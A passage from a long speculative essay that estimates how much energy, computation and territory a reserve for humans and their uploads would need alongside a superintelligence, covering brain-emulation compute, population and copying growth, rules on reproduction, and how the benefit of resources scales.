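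Biological people would probably run out of building material before they ran out of light. The bodies of 4 × 10^22 people would weigh about 40 percent as much as Earth, and people in space also need air, soil, walls and shielding. At 100 tons each, a plausible guess for a roomy habitat, the Solar System's four rocky planets contain enough matter for about 10^20 people, who would use 0.3 percent of the Sun's output. So 10^10 is a reasonable figure if people live on a planet, but taking the rocky planets apart to build habitats could support about ten billion times as many.

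Anyone setting the size of the human domain therefore has to decide how people will live in it as well as how many there will be. The same number of people could need all of a star's output with one way of life and only a small fraction of it with another.

### How much computation a mind needs

The upload figure depends on how much computation it takes to run a person, which is very uncertain. Researchers usually measure this computation in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where one operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

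Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), which compares several ways to make the estimate. One is to count the signals that pass between neurons and estimate the arithmetic needed to model their effects. Another is to take the computation that software uses to do the job of one part of the brain, such as the early stages of vision, and scale it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives most weight to the counting method, which suggests between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that matching the brain takes more than 10^21.

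Later work has not narrowed the range much. Sharma prefers 10^16 and warns that it could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a higher range, from about 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18. But that calculation multiplies the brain's 86 billion neurons by a neuron's maximum firing rate, and real neurons fire far less often, so the result is better read as an upper limit.

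Carlsmith's question also doesn't quite fit uploads. He asks how much computation would match what people can do, and a machine might match it by working in a completely different way. An upload has to be a particular person, with that person's memories and character, which may require copying the brain's internal workings. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that running such a copy would take 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s for the three levels of detail that experts at their workshop found most plausible.

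The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues calls the requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter, and cites a range of 10^15 to 10^30 from the 2008 work. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a simplified model of a human brain would fit on one of the largest clusters that companies have built for AI. Software that updates each connection only when a signal arrives could reduce the computation needed by several orders of magnitude. However, the simplified models have no mechanism for long-term learning, so an upload of this kind could not form new memories, and few people would accept that as survival.

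There is some reason to doubt the highest estimates. Landauer's principle, a result in physics, sets the least energy that a computer must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information:

E = kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. So if an emulation takes 10^25 FLOP/s, most of that arithmetic probably simulates the chemistry of brain cells rather than anything the person thinks or remembers. A superintelligence might well find a way to emulate the person with less computation. The argument is not conclusive, as Carlsmith says of his own estimate from the same principle, and it would not reassure someone who believed that every molecule mattered to who they are.

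### What a star-sized computer could do

Bradbury's 10^42 operations per second is uncertain too. Dividing it by the Sun's power output gives 2.5 × 10^15 operations per joule, about half the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^17 operations per second on 20 watts. This is why Bostrom's uploads use about as much power as brains do.

Present hardware is much less efficient. Sharma assumes 10^12 FLOP per joule for AI chips in 2026, after allowing for the energy used in cooling and moving data. At that efficiency, a star's entire output would support 3.8 × 10^38 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of Bradbury's figure. A mind that needs 10^17 FLOP/s would use 100 kW, ten times the allowance for a biological person. Uploading would save energy only if chips improve a great deal or minds turn out to need less computation.

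Bradbury's estimate is well below the physical limit. At room temperature, Landauer's principle allows 3.5 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule, or about 10^47 per second with a star's power output. One floating-point operation involves many erasures. If it takes a thousand, the limit is around 10^44 operations per second, a hundred times the estimate.

Wright finds that nesting the shells has little or no advantage, although Bradbury expected it to help because each shell would run on the waste heat of the one inside it. A colder computer can do more with each joule, but it needs more surface to get rid of its heat. Halving the temperature doubles the erasures per joule and multiplies the required area by 16. If hardware is scarce, the best design is a small, hot sphere close to the star.

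The next table combines the estimates to show how many uploads one Sun-like star could run at normal human speed. A mind that ran a thousand times faster would need about a thousand times the power.

| FLOP/s per mind | Where the estimate comes from | Uploads per star with 2026 chips | Uploads per star with Bradbury's computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Probably enough to match human abilities | 4 × 10^23 | 10^27 |
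| 10^17 | Bostrom's 2003 figure | 4 × 10^21 | 10^25 |
| 10^22 | Detailed emulation | 4 × 10^16 | 10^20 |
| 10^25 | More detailed emulation | 4 × 10^13 | 10^17 |
| 10^30 | Top of the 2008 range | 4 × 10^8 | 10^12 |

The entries differ by a factor of more than 10^18, so 10^25 uploads per star is a very uncertain estimate. The uncertainty hardly matters for people alive today, though. In the worst case, where minds take the most computation and chips don't improve, 8 billion uploads would need 20 stars like the Sun, or 2 × 10^-19 of reachable starlight. On Bostrom's assumptions they would need 8 × 10^-36 of that starlight, less than a hundredth of what the same people would need if they kept their bodies and used 10 kW each.

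The uncertainty matters more for a population that keeps growing, because it leaves open how many people a reserve can hold. A reserve of one star could be full at 400 million minds or at 10^27.

### Waiting for a colder universe

All of these figures assume that people use starlight as it is produced. People might be able to do far more with the same resources by saving them for later. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest that advanced civilizations might be dormant now because they are waiting for the universe to cool. They call this aestivation, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot season, and propose it as a reason astronomers see no aliens.

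By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, so a computer can use the least energy when it releases its heat into the coldest thing available. In the long run that is the cosmic background radiation, the faint glow left over from the early universe. It is now at 2.7 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and it cools as space expands. After about 1.4 trillion years it will stop cooling at around 3 × 10^-30 kelvin, because an accelerating universe has a faint radiation of its own that never fades. One joule could then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as it can today. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the mass of Earth, converted to energy at that point, could power more computation than the whole observable universe could if a civilization used it up now.

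Nobody could achieve the full 10^30 gain in practice. Every erasure warms the computer, which then has to cool down. For a civilization the size of a supercluster of galaxies, one erasure at the lowest temperature would mean a pause of about 10^17 years. Matter also may not last long enough, since protons might decay. If the supercluster had to use up its ordinary matter within 10^33 years, its own activity would keep it at about 8 millionths of a kelvin, and the gain over today would be about 350,000. If matter is stable, Sandberg and colleagues think 10^-8 kelvin is more realistic than the minimum temperature, and the gain would then be about 300 million. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build hardware that works reliably at such temperatures, and treats the whole idea as an upper bound.

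Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that there is no reason to wait. Erasing a bit moves disorder, or entropy, from the computer's memory into something else, which Sandberg and colleagues assume must be the background radiation. But the universe is full of things that could absorb more entropy, and a computer can use those instead.

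Take two objects, one hot and one cold. An engine that runs on the flow of heat between them can power the erasures and push the entropy into the colder object. This works until both reach the same temperature. The total number of erasures depends only on how far the objects were from maximum entropy at the start:

bits erased = (S_max − S) ÷ (k ln 2)

S is the objects' entropy at the start, and S_max is the most they can hold without gaining energy. The temperature of the background does not appear in the formula, so the civilization gets the same number of erasures now or in a trillion years. Waiting helps only after a civilization has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it to one temperature. Bennett and colleagues add that the same reasoning applies to uses of energy other than computation, such as moving matter around to make galaxy-sized works of art.

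The objection looks thermodynamically correct, but it applies only to computers that keep their waste heat in objects they control. An ordinary Dyson sphere radiates its heat into space. Bennett and colleagues accept that releasing entropy into the background while the background is still warm can forfeit a later gain. They also accept that their simple model leaves out much of real cosmology, and that the benefit of waiting might disappear in a better model. So a patient civilization might still get more from its resources than an impatient one, but probably by a factor smaller than 10^30, and it would not have to sit idle in the meantime.

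For the size of the human share, it makes no difference who is right, provided that waiting would help equally everywhere. Call the human domain's resources H, the optimized remainder's resources R, and the gain from waiting m. Measured by the computation that each could support, the share is:

mH ÷ (mH + mR) = H ÷ (H + R)

The gain cancels even if people inside the reserve don't wait to use its resources, as biological people couldn't, since they need warmth and food now. The AI gives up the computation it could eventually have done with the reserve's resources, mH, out of the m(H + R) it could have done with everything, so the fraction it loses is H/(H + R).

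Waiting does change which unit to use, because a civilization that saves its resources cares about mass rather than starlight. The Milky Way's share is less than a tenth as large by mass as by starlight.

The cancellation fails if some places benefit more than others. A large cluster of galaxies has more surface to lose heat from than the Local Group does, so computers there could probably run colder at the same power. That would make resources near Earth less valuable than average, and the AI would lose less by reserving them. For the Milky Way to account for even 1 percent of everything the AI could compute, each unit of its starlight would have to support about ten million times as much computation as a unit of starlight elsewhere, and nothing known about our galaxy suggests that.

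## How fast human and uploaded populations could fill a reserve

A reserve the size of a star or a galaxy is generous for 8 billion people. How long it stays generous depends on how fast its population grows, since people have children and uploads could copy themselves.

### What demographers expect

World population will probably stop growing this century. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives an 80 percent chance of a peak before 2100, up from about 30 percent a decade earlier. Its central projection has population peaking at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect an earlier and lower peak, at about 9 billion around 2056. IntelliNews's *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that they think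 births worldwide have probably already fallen below the level needed for each generation to replace the one before.

The population may not level off after the peak. IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes projections to 2300 by the demographer Samir KC. In the central scenario, women eventually average 1.75 children and the population falls to about 4.2 billion. The other scenarios range from about 1 billion to more than 15 billion. *Long-term population projections* (2024) estimates how many people would ever live if fertility stayed below replacement. The total never passes about 150 billion, of whom about 120 billion have already been born. In that case, the sunlight reaching Earth would be enough for everyone until the Sun grew too bright.

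Heredity might reverse the decline. Children from large families make up a disproportionate share of each generation, and they partly inherit the traits that led their parents to have many children. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the UN's forecasting model. They assumed that genetic differences account for 30 percent of the variation in family size, in line with studies of twins and families. This raised projected fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion, with no sign of leveling off.

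So far, the evidence has gone against a rebound in fertility. The UN's population projection for 2100 is now about a billion lower than the baseline Collins and Page used. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, find that where lifetime births per woman have fallen low, they have not rebounded. To grow, a high-fertility group must also keep enough of its children in the group. If its women average three children each, the group still shrinks once more than about 30 percent of those children grow up to have small families like everyone else. Over thousands of years, though, a single group that kept both its customs and its children would be enough to restart growth, and that is hard to rule out.

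Longer lives would probably add fewer people than one might expect. The demographers Leonid Gavrilov and Natalia Gavrilova modeled a Sweden in which people stopped aging at 60. According to More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*, women would typically live to 180, yet the population would grow by only 22 percent in a century. With normal aging, it would shrink by a third. Gavrilov and Gavrilova explain in *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova* that if women average fewer than two children, the population approaches an upper limit, however long people live.

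The limit is easy to calculate if nobody ever dies. Suppose women average 1.5 children, so each generation is three quarters the size of the last. The generations then add up to:

1 + 0.75 + 0.75² + 0.75³ + … = 4 times the first generation

With exactly two children per woman, the population would grow without limit, but by the same number of people each generation instead of the same percentage. Eight billion people would become 16 billion after 30 years and 24 billion after 60. Because this growth doesn't compound, the population would take about 4 trillion years to reach 10^21, the number of people the Milky Way could hold with 10^10 around each star.

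### Exponential growth against cubic expansion

If a population grows at a constant rate g, the time it takes to fill a reserve is:

t = ln(K ÷ N) ÷ g

N is the number of people at the start and K is the number the reserve can hold. The table assumes 10^10 people at the start, room for 10^10 people per star and, for now, instant travel.

| Growth per year | Time to fill the Milky Way (10^21 people) | Time to fill every reachable star (10^32 people) |
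|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 2,500 years | 5,000 years |
| 0.1 percent | 25,000 years | 50,000 years |
| 0.01 percent | 250,000 years | 500,000 years |

The reachable universe has a hundred billion times as many stars as the Milky Way, but taking all of them would only double the time needed to fill them. Collecting all of a Sun-like star's light would multiply its capacity by about 4 × 10^12, but at 1 percent annual growth that adds only 2,900 years. Even the modest fertility in Collins and Page's forecast, an average of 2.21 children with generations 30 years apart, means growth of about 0.17 percent a year, which would still fill the Milky Way in 15,000 years.

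Such calculations have a poor record as forecasts. In 1975, the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner extended the historical trend, in which growth sped up as the population rose, and found that the human population would become infinite in 2026. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) revisited his work and found that growth had slowed instead. The table is better read as giving the longest time a given growth rate could last.

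With real ships, growth would have to slow even sooner. If ships leave in all directions at speed v, the space they can have reached after t years is a sphere of volume:

V = (4/3)π(vt)³

The volume that ships can reach grows as the cube of time, so after t years its growth rate is 3/t per year, whatever the ships' speed. It is growing by 1 percent a year after 300 years and by only 0.1 percent a year after 3,000 years.

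By year 300, the ships would have passed many more stars than people needed, so crowding would begin later. Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, puts the density of stars near the Sun at 0.004 per cubic light-year and the thickness of the galaxy at about 1,000 light-years. On those figures, a population growing at 1 percent a year would need every star within reach of ships traveling at the speed of light after about 1,750 years. With ships at half that speed, this would happen only about 150 years sooner. After that, the population could grow no faster than its territory. In a flat galaxy, the territory grows at a yearly rate of 2/t, where t is the number of years since expansion began. That rate would be about 0.1 percent by then and would keep falling.

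McInnes had described a similar limit in 2002 and called it the "light cage". In this version, settlers take only as much space as they need, so the edge of their territory has to move ever faster to keep up with the population. At 1 percent growth, the edge reaches the speed of light 300 light-years from home. Wiley repeats the calculation for a frontier that advances at 5 percent of the speed of light because settlers stop to build new ships. The limit is then 15 light-years, and only 52 stars are that close to Earth.

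McInnes expected a civilization that hit the limit to collapse. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) objects that this prediction treats thousands of separate settlements as a single economy. Early humans spread across the continents by founding new tribes, whether or not the old ones lasted. Settlements at the frontier could likewise keep founding others while older ones stopped growing or failed. McInnes had considered a civilization that grows only at its frontier and could fill the galaxy within a few million years. Wiley finds no good reason to dismiss this possibility. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, also allow for this slower growth but doubt that any civilization can keep growing exponentially.

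The objection is right that a civilization could survive the limit, but its older settlements would still have to stop growing. At 1 percent annual growth, a star with 10^10 people gains 100 million people a year. In Wiley's example, a fusion-powered starship program sends out one ship with 200 colonists every 20 years. A superintelligence could presumably send far more, but most nearby stars would be filling up too.

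The far edge of the Milky Way is about 75,000 light-years away, so ships at half the speed of light would need 150,000 years to reach it. If the population grew by more than about 0.02 percent a year on average, people would run out of room near home while much of the galaxy was still empty. A larger reserve would not allow much faster growth. Reaching half of the galaxies within range takes 30 billion years, so a population spreading through all of them could double only about once every 400 million years on average.

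### Copying without birth or childhood

An upload's copy would be an adult from the start, with all the skills and memories of the original. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, so the number of digital minds could grow until something else limited it. The first limit would be hardware, which companies would keep building as long as the minds running on it earned more than it cost.

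The next table assumes that 10^10 uploads double their numbers every month, that each uses 40 watts, and that hardware keeps up.

| Uploads | Doublings | Time | Power they would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^15 | 19 | 1.6 years | All the sunlight Earth intercepts |
| 10^25 | 50 | 4.2 years | The Sun's whole output |
| 10^36 | 86 | 7 years | All the Milky Way's starlight |
| 10^45 | 116 | 10 years | All reachable starlight |

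The last two rows are impossible because nothing can travel that fast. By the time a ship moving at almost the speed of light reached the nearest star, the uploads at home would be using all the Sun's power.

Monthly doubling is only an illustration. Fifty doublings would require machines to turn planets into computers, and nobody knows how long that would take. Even if each doubling took ten years, the uploads would fill the Solar System within 500 years. Uncertainty about how much computation a mind needs also matters much less for the time needed to fill a reserve. A population that doubled monthly would grow from 400 million minds, the lowest estimate of a star's capacity, to 10^27, the highest, in about five years.

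A preference for few copies, like the preference for few children in rich countries today, would keep the upload population small only if nearly all uploads shared it. If only one upload in a billion wanted to multiply, those ten uploads would need 30 more doublings to reach 10^25 than the whole population would, a delay of two and a half years. Collins and Page's argument also applies much more strongly to uploads. In their model, children only partly inherit their parents' tendency to have large families. But a copy begins with exactly the same wishes as the original, so an upload that wants many copies will produce copies that want the same.

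Copying could also push wages down to the cost of staying alive, as the economist Robin Hanson has argued since *If Uploads Come First* (1994). If an upload earns more than it costs to run, someone can profit by running another copy to do the same work. Each extra worker lowers the wage slightly, and copying continues until there is no profit left. In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson gives the resulting wage as the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training the original, plus whatever it takes to get two suitable uploads to compete for the job.

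Biological people could not live on that, because an upload running on 40 watts would have an energy bill 1/250 of a person's. Wages may not fall at once. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes an earlier period in which machines do only a few jobs and raise human wages by making workers more productive. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* says better technology could hold wages up for a time, but predicts that they will fall in the long run because investment cannot create more land or energy.

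Hanson expects total wealth to rise despite low wages, and people who owned some of it could live very well without working. In an exchange described at Econlib, he says the small fraction of future humans who are not robots might keep a high standard of living, while most of our descendants live near subsistence. People in a reserve would therefore depend on what they owned, and would stay rich only as long as they did not have to share it with every new mind.

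An equal basic income could quickly become too small to support a biological person. Suppose 10^10 people share the Sun's output equally, giving each 4 × 10^16 watts, and every new upload also gets an equal share. If the number of uploads doubles monthly, after 42 months the share falls below the 10 kW that a biological person needs. Sharing the output of the whole Milky Way, even with instant travel, would delay this by about three years. Shulman and Bostrom consider paying different amounts so that everyone benefits equally, but this favors minds that are cheap to run. The same money might buy a year of life for a digital mind or a day for a human.

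### Rules on reproduction and copying

So any fixed domain would eventually fill up unless growth were restricted or people happened to restrain themselves. Technology could delay this, but not for long. If uploads doubled monthly, they would use up a hundredfold gain in computing efficiency in seven months, and 100 doublings would use up even the suggested 10^30 gain from waiting until the universe cools.

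The size of a reserve therefore depends on the rule its inhabitants follow about creating new people. Shulman and Bostrom suggest judging any rule for digital minds by asking whether it would be acceptable for humans with the same abilities. They imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Governments would probably restrict its use, since even a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. The example seems a good reply to anyone who thinks reproductive liberty has no limits, but it is weaker support for any particular restriction, because governments have often restricted reproduction in ways that were plainly wrong.

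A quota would limit the number of children or copies each mind could have, and its exact size matters a great deal. If every mind, including the copies, could make one copy, 10^10 uploads would need 10^15 rounds of copying to reach 10^25, but only about 50 if each could make two. For biological people who never died, a quota of one child per person would give the steady growth described earlier, and 8 billion people could keep it up for about 75,000 years on all of Earth's sunlight, or for trillions of years in the Milky Way. The best argument for making the reserve much bigger than today's population needs is probably that people could have families and live indefinitely without anyone having to die to make room.

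But a quota interferes with one of the most personal decisions people make. Someone would also have to enforce it against every mind in the reserve, because a few uploads that ignored it could soon outnumber everyone else. If minds run at different speeds, a quota also limits the wrong thing, because faster minds use more power. Applying the quota only to uploads would spare biological parents but would be hard to justify. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a principle under which two minds that work the same way and have the same experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

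The rules could instead require parents to provide an endowment for each new mind. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. If the endowment is a permanent share of the reserve's power, the largest possible population is the reserve's total power divided by the endowment per person. With a million watts for each person, the Sun could support 4 × 10^20 people, all of them rich by present standards.

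The objection is that only people with property could have children. Someone who began with an equal share of the Sun's output could endow about 40 billion children at a million watts each, but if each child received only that minimum, none of them could endow a child of their own. The first generation would have almost complete reproductive liberty and could leave its descendants with none. Requiring the same endowment for every child also raises a problem of equal treatment, because a million watts is 100 times what a biological person needs and 25,000 times what an upload needs. Uploads would have to give their children much more than they require. An endowment based on need would let uploads have 250 children with the energy required for one biological child.

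Another possibility is to count an upload and all its copies as one claimant. Shulman and Bostrom propose something like this for elections, where anyone who made copies would share a single vote with them. If the same rule applied to income, an upload could make any number of copies without increasing their combined share or taking anything from its neighbors.

This rule works best for copies that exist briefly and then merge or stop. A copy that has lived separately for 50 years has its own friends and memories, and it did not choose to be one of a million. Another of Shulman and Bostrom's principles is that how a mind came into existence should not affect its moral status. Human twins do not share a vote, and it is hard to see why two uploads with equally separate lives should. The rule would also be easy to evade. An upload could alter each copy until it no longer counted as a copy, or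 design a new mind from scratch, so officials would have to decide how much difference makes a new person.

The least intrusive option is a fixed border with free growth inside it. No one would need permission to have a child or make a copy, and the rest of the universe would be safe as long as the border held. But the people inside would still be in danger. Biological humans would compete for energy with minds that need much less of it, and hardware owners might erase older minds to make room for more productive ones. If uploads could vote, they could also use their majority to change the property laws that kept humans alive.

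Hanson might not consider such a place a failure, since he expects most uploads to value their lives even if those lives are hard or short. But Bostrom's preserve was meant to let people flourish, and a crowded reserve at subsistence would defeat that purpose. Shulman and Bostrom suggest filling the population with contented digital minds who want to protect humans and would design their successors to do the same. They also ask whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences so precisely, which many people would object to if parents did it to their children.

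The inhabitants could also divide the reserve into many smaller ones, each with its own border. The Milky Way has at least a dozen stars for every person now alive, so families or communities could each have several and choose their own rules. Anyone who wanted a trillion descendants would crowd only their own stars. Wiley thinks the difficulty of moving large numbers of people between stars would protect settlements from their neighbors' problems, but uploads could travel as radio signals, so their neighbors would have to refuse to run them to keep them out. Within a few centuries, some people might be living at subsistence next to almost empty stars because their ancestors had more children or made more copies. Equal treatment seems to require sharing the empty stars with them, but if everyone could count on that, the most prolific groups could again fill the whole reserve.

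## What people might want or claim beyond their needs

Even if a population never grew, its members might want far more than they need. How much they would benefit from the extra determines whether they would lose almost nothing or almost everything by having only a small share.

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources between humans and "super-beneficiaries", their term for minds that turn resources into well-being with superhuman efficiency:

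- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 percent and humans get 0.01 percent.

"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" considers a split that gives humans 0.01 percent of resources and super-beneficiaries the rest. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and by that standard the paper judges the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It suggests that ordinary humans may find the split "90+%" as desirable as owning everything, because 0.01 percent would still be many orders of magnitude more than humanity has today.

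That 0.01 percent would contain two million galaxies, one for every 4,000 people now alive. Together they would emit as much starlight as 100,000 Milky Ways, so this split is far more generous to humans than Bostrom's original preserve.

The utilitarian case for giving away the rest is that digital minds could get more happiness from the same resources than people do. Most human pleasures fade with boredom and tolerance. Engineers could design a digital mind without either, run it thousands of times faster than a brain, or give it wishes that are easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. The last method works only if satisfying a preference is good in itself. The philosopher Robert Nozick called a being that gains more from resources than everyone else loses a "utility monster". He meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, which seems to require sacrificing everyone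 else to such a being.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend the split partly as a hedge against moral error and partly because it could prevent a conflict. If the alternative is a winner-take-all contest, humans who value 0.01 percent of the resources at 90 percent of the value of having them all should accept the split unless their chance of winning is above 90 percent. Utilitarians should accept it unless their own chance is above 99.99 percent. Both sides would then prefer the split under almost any balance of power. But if 0.01 percent of the resources gave humans only 0.01 percent of the benefit, they should prefer the contest even with a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. The bargain therefore depends on the 90 percent figure, for which Shulman and Bostrom offer no calculation.

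### Testing the 90 percent figure

Economists often assume that the benefit of income rises with its logarithm, so that each tenfold increase is worth as much as the one before. The same assumption for power gives:

benefit = log₁₀(power per person ÷ 100 W)

The benefit is zero at 100 watts, which is bare survival. If 8 billion people owned everything within reach, each would have 5 × 10^36 watts, which is 34.7 factors of ten above survival. Cutting their share to 0.01 percent removes four of those factors:

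30.7 ÷ 34.7 = 88 percent

That is close to Shulman and Bostrom's figure. The table compares a logarithmic benefit with three other assumptions. If the benefit is linear, doubling the power doubles the benefit. If it rises with the tenth root of power, doubling the benefit takes 1,024 times as much power. In the last column, the benefit levels off, following the formula 1 − (100 W ÷ power per person).

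| Human domain | Power per person | Linear | Tenth root | Logarithm | Leveling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent of starlight | 5 × 10^32 W | 10^-4 | 40% | 88% | Almost 100% |
| The Milky Way | 5 × 10^27 W | 10^-9 | 13% | 74% | Almost 100% |
| The Sun | 5 × 10^16 W | 10^-20 | 1% | 42% | Almost 100% |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 2.5 × 10^7 W | 5 × 10^-30 | 0.1% | 16% | 99.9996% |

The starting point for the logarithm matters little. Measuring from 10 kilowatts leaves the first figure at 88 percent and lowers the Milky Way's to 73 percent and the Sun's to 39 percent. A larger population lowers the figures more. With 10^20 people, the three figures are 84, 63 and 19 percent. Eight billion people would need about 0.034 percent of the starlight to get 90 percent of the benefit.

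The choice of formula relating benefit to resources matters far more than any of this. Even with the tenth root, which rises very slowly, 0.01 percent of the resources would provide only 40 percent of the benefit. For it to provide 90 percent, benefit would have to rise as a fixed power of resources with an exponent of about 0.011 or less. At that exponent, doubling everything a person owned would make them less than 1 percent better off.

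That may be how most people feel about galaxies. Someone who valued power by its logarithm would trade an equal share of the Milky Way for a 75 percent chance of an equal share of everything and a 25 percent chance of bare survival. Few people would take that bet, which suggests that the benefit of power grows more slowly than its logarithm, in which case the 90 percent figure is too low. This is weak evidence, since people may also refuse because they dislike risk, but it is hard to see what the winner could do that a share of the Milky Way would not already allow.

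### What one person could do with a galaxy

Shulman and Bostrom begin their paper with reasons to expect human benefit to level off as resources grow. Human biology limits how long people live, how much joy they can feel and how much they can gain from more resources. Some things people want also stay scarce however much there is of everything else. For example, doubling everyone's galaxies would not help someone who wants to be richer than the neighbors.

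The counterargument is that technology could remove the biological limits. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom suggested that an advanced civilization could spend resources on longer lives and greater mental powers, and that these need not bring sharply diminishing returns. It is not obvious that a second century of life is worth less than the first, in the way that a second house is. If lifespan grew in proportion to resources, a person with a thousand galaxies could live a thousand times as long as a person with one. The person with one galaxy might then see themselves as dying early more than as being rich.

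Uploads could turn energy into experience quite directly. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to run at least thousands and perhaps millions of times faster than brains. Extra hardware would then add experience almost in proportion, until the machines approached their physical limits and each further increase in speed took more resources.

A rough calculation shows how much of this one person could use. Take an upload that needs 40 watts at normal speed and runs a million times faster, on 40 million watts. Suppose that it lives for 10^33 years, the deadline that Sandberg and colleagues considered in case matter decays. It would use about 10^48 joules. An average star, with half the Sun's mass, gives off at most 9 × 10^43 joules over its life, so the upload would need the light of about 14,000 stars. Lives of that length for all 8 billion people would take:

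8 × 10^9 × 14,000 ÷ 10^22 = 10^-8 of reachable stars

This is more than the Milky Way could supply, and it is the best reason so far to think that a single galaxy might be too little for people alive today. But it is still a ten-thousandth of the 0.01 percent in Shulman and Bostrom's split. If everyone lived at normal human speed, they could reach the same date with a millionth as much, about 100 million stars. So even if benefit is strictly proportional to length of life, it probably stops rising long before a person owns a galaxy. This would not hold if matter never decays, or if hardware can run minds much more than a million times faster than brains.

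A human mind also has limited room for memories. After enough centuries, it would have to forget old experiences to keep new ones, and many people would care less about a year so distant that nothing of their present self remained. To keep benefiting, they would have to enlarge their minds, so the case for linear returns eventually depends on how valuable a bigger mind is.

Nobody knows how well-being changes with the size of a mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a mind's well-being grows more slowly than the resources it uses, building vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most total well-being. If it grows faster, a few giant minds would be best. Someone who wanted to enlarge their own mind would face diminishing returns in the first case and increasing returns in the second. With increasing returns, even two million galaxies might leave humanity with far less than 0.01 percent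 of the possible benefit.

Physics makes the second case hard to believe on the largest scales. A signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so a mind that filled the galaxy could have a thought involving all its parts only about once in that time. The parts would think separately most of the time, much like a population. A person who expanded that far might also not survive as the same person, a worry Shulman and Bostrom raise about much smaller changes.

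It therefore looks possible for a person's own well-being to grow in proportion to their resources up to thousands of stars, but doubtful beyond that. Linear returns are easier to defend for wants that aren't about one's own life. Someone might want as many descendants as possible, or as many worlds as possible following their religion. For such a person, two galaxies would be twice as good as one. If even a small minority has wants like these, humanity as a whole would not be easy to satisfy, although nearly all its members would be.

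### From a star each to a galaxy each

People could also claim galaxies they can't use. On many moral views, giving away one's own property is generous but not required, and taking someone else's is wrong even if the property would do more good elsewhere. If humanity already owns the reachable universe, the question becomes how much people are willing to give up, rather than how much a superintelligence should leave for them.

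It isn't clear why humanity would own distant galaxies, since nobody has visited one or done any work there. An equal division of unowned resources seems fair, but once digital minds with the same moral status exist, it would have to include them, and they could multiply their claims by copying themselves. Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways to defend a special claim for humans. Some theories base fair shares on bargaining power, which would favor humans while they had more of it. Others allow communities to favor their own members, as governments do when they pay benefits to citizens and not to poorer foreigners. The first defense is close to the principle that might makes right. The second would also cover any digital minds that lived and worked alongside people, and Shulman and Bostrom ask whether leaving them out would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy.

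The size of an equal claim depends heavily on the unit:

- One average star per person would take 8 × 10^9 of 10^22 stars, or about 10^-12 of the total.
- One average galaxy per person would take 8 billion of 20 billion galaxies, or 40 percent.

Under the logarithmic formula, a star each would give people 65 percent of the benefit of owning everything. A galaxy each would give them 99 percent, but would take up nearly half the reachable universe.

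There may not be enough reachable galaxies for everyone to have one. Ships would have to average at least 74 percent of light speed to reach 8 billion galaxies, and at half the speed of light they could reach fewer than one for every three people. If the population reached 10.3 billion before anyone divided the galaxies, giving each person one would take more than half of the full 20 billion.

The stars could be divided unequally, in proportion to present wealth. *If the stars were given out today* calculates the shares from the bank UBS's wealth figures, assuming $450 trillion of wealth and 2 × 10^21 reachable stars. Each dollar would then entitle its owner to about 4.4 million stars. People with less than $10,000 make up almost 40 percent of the population and own 0.5 percent of the wealth. On average, each would get about 3 percent as many stars as the Milky Way has, although anyone with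 no savings would get none. People with more than a million dollars would average about 80 Milky Ways each, and the 26 people with more than $50 billion would average about five million Milky Ways each.

The millionaires would have about 2,500 times as much as the poorest group. By the logarithmic formula, the poorest group would still be 91 percent as well off as the millionaires. If benefit is linear, it would be 0.04 percent as well off. Whether people should accept unequal shares therefore depends on how benefit grows with resources, as does whether humanity should accept a small share.

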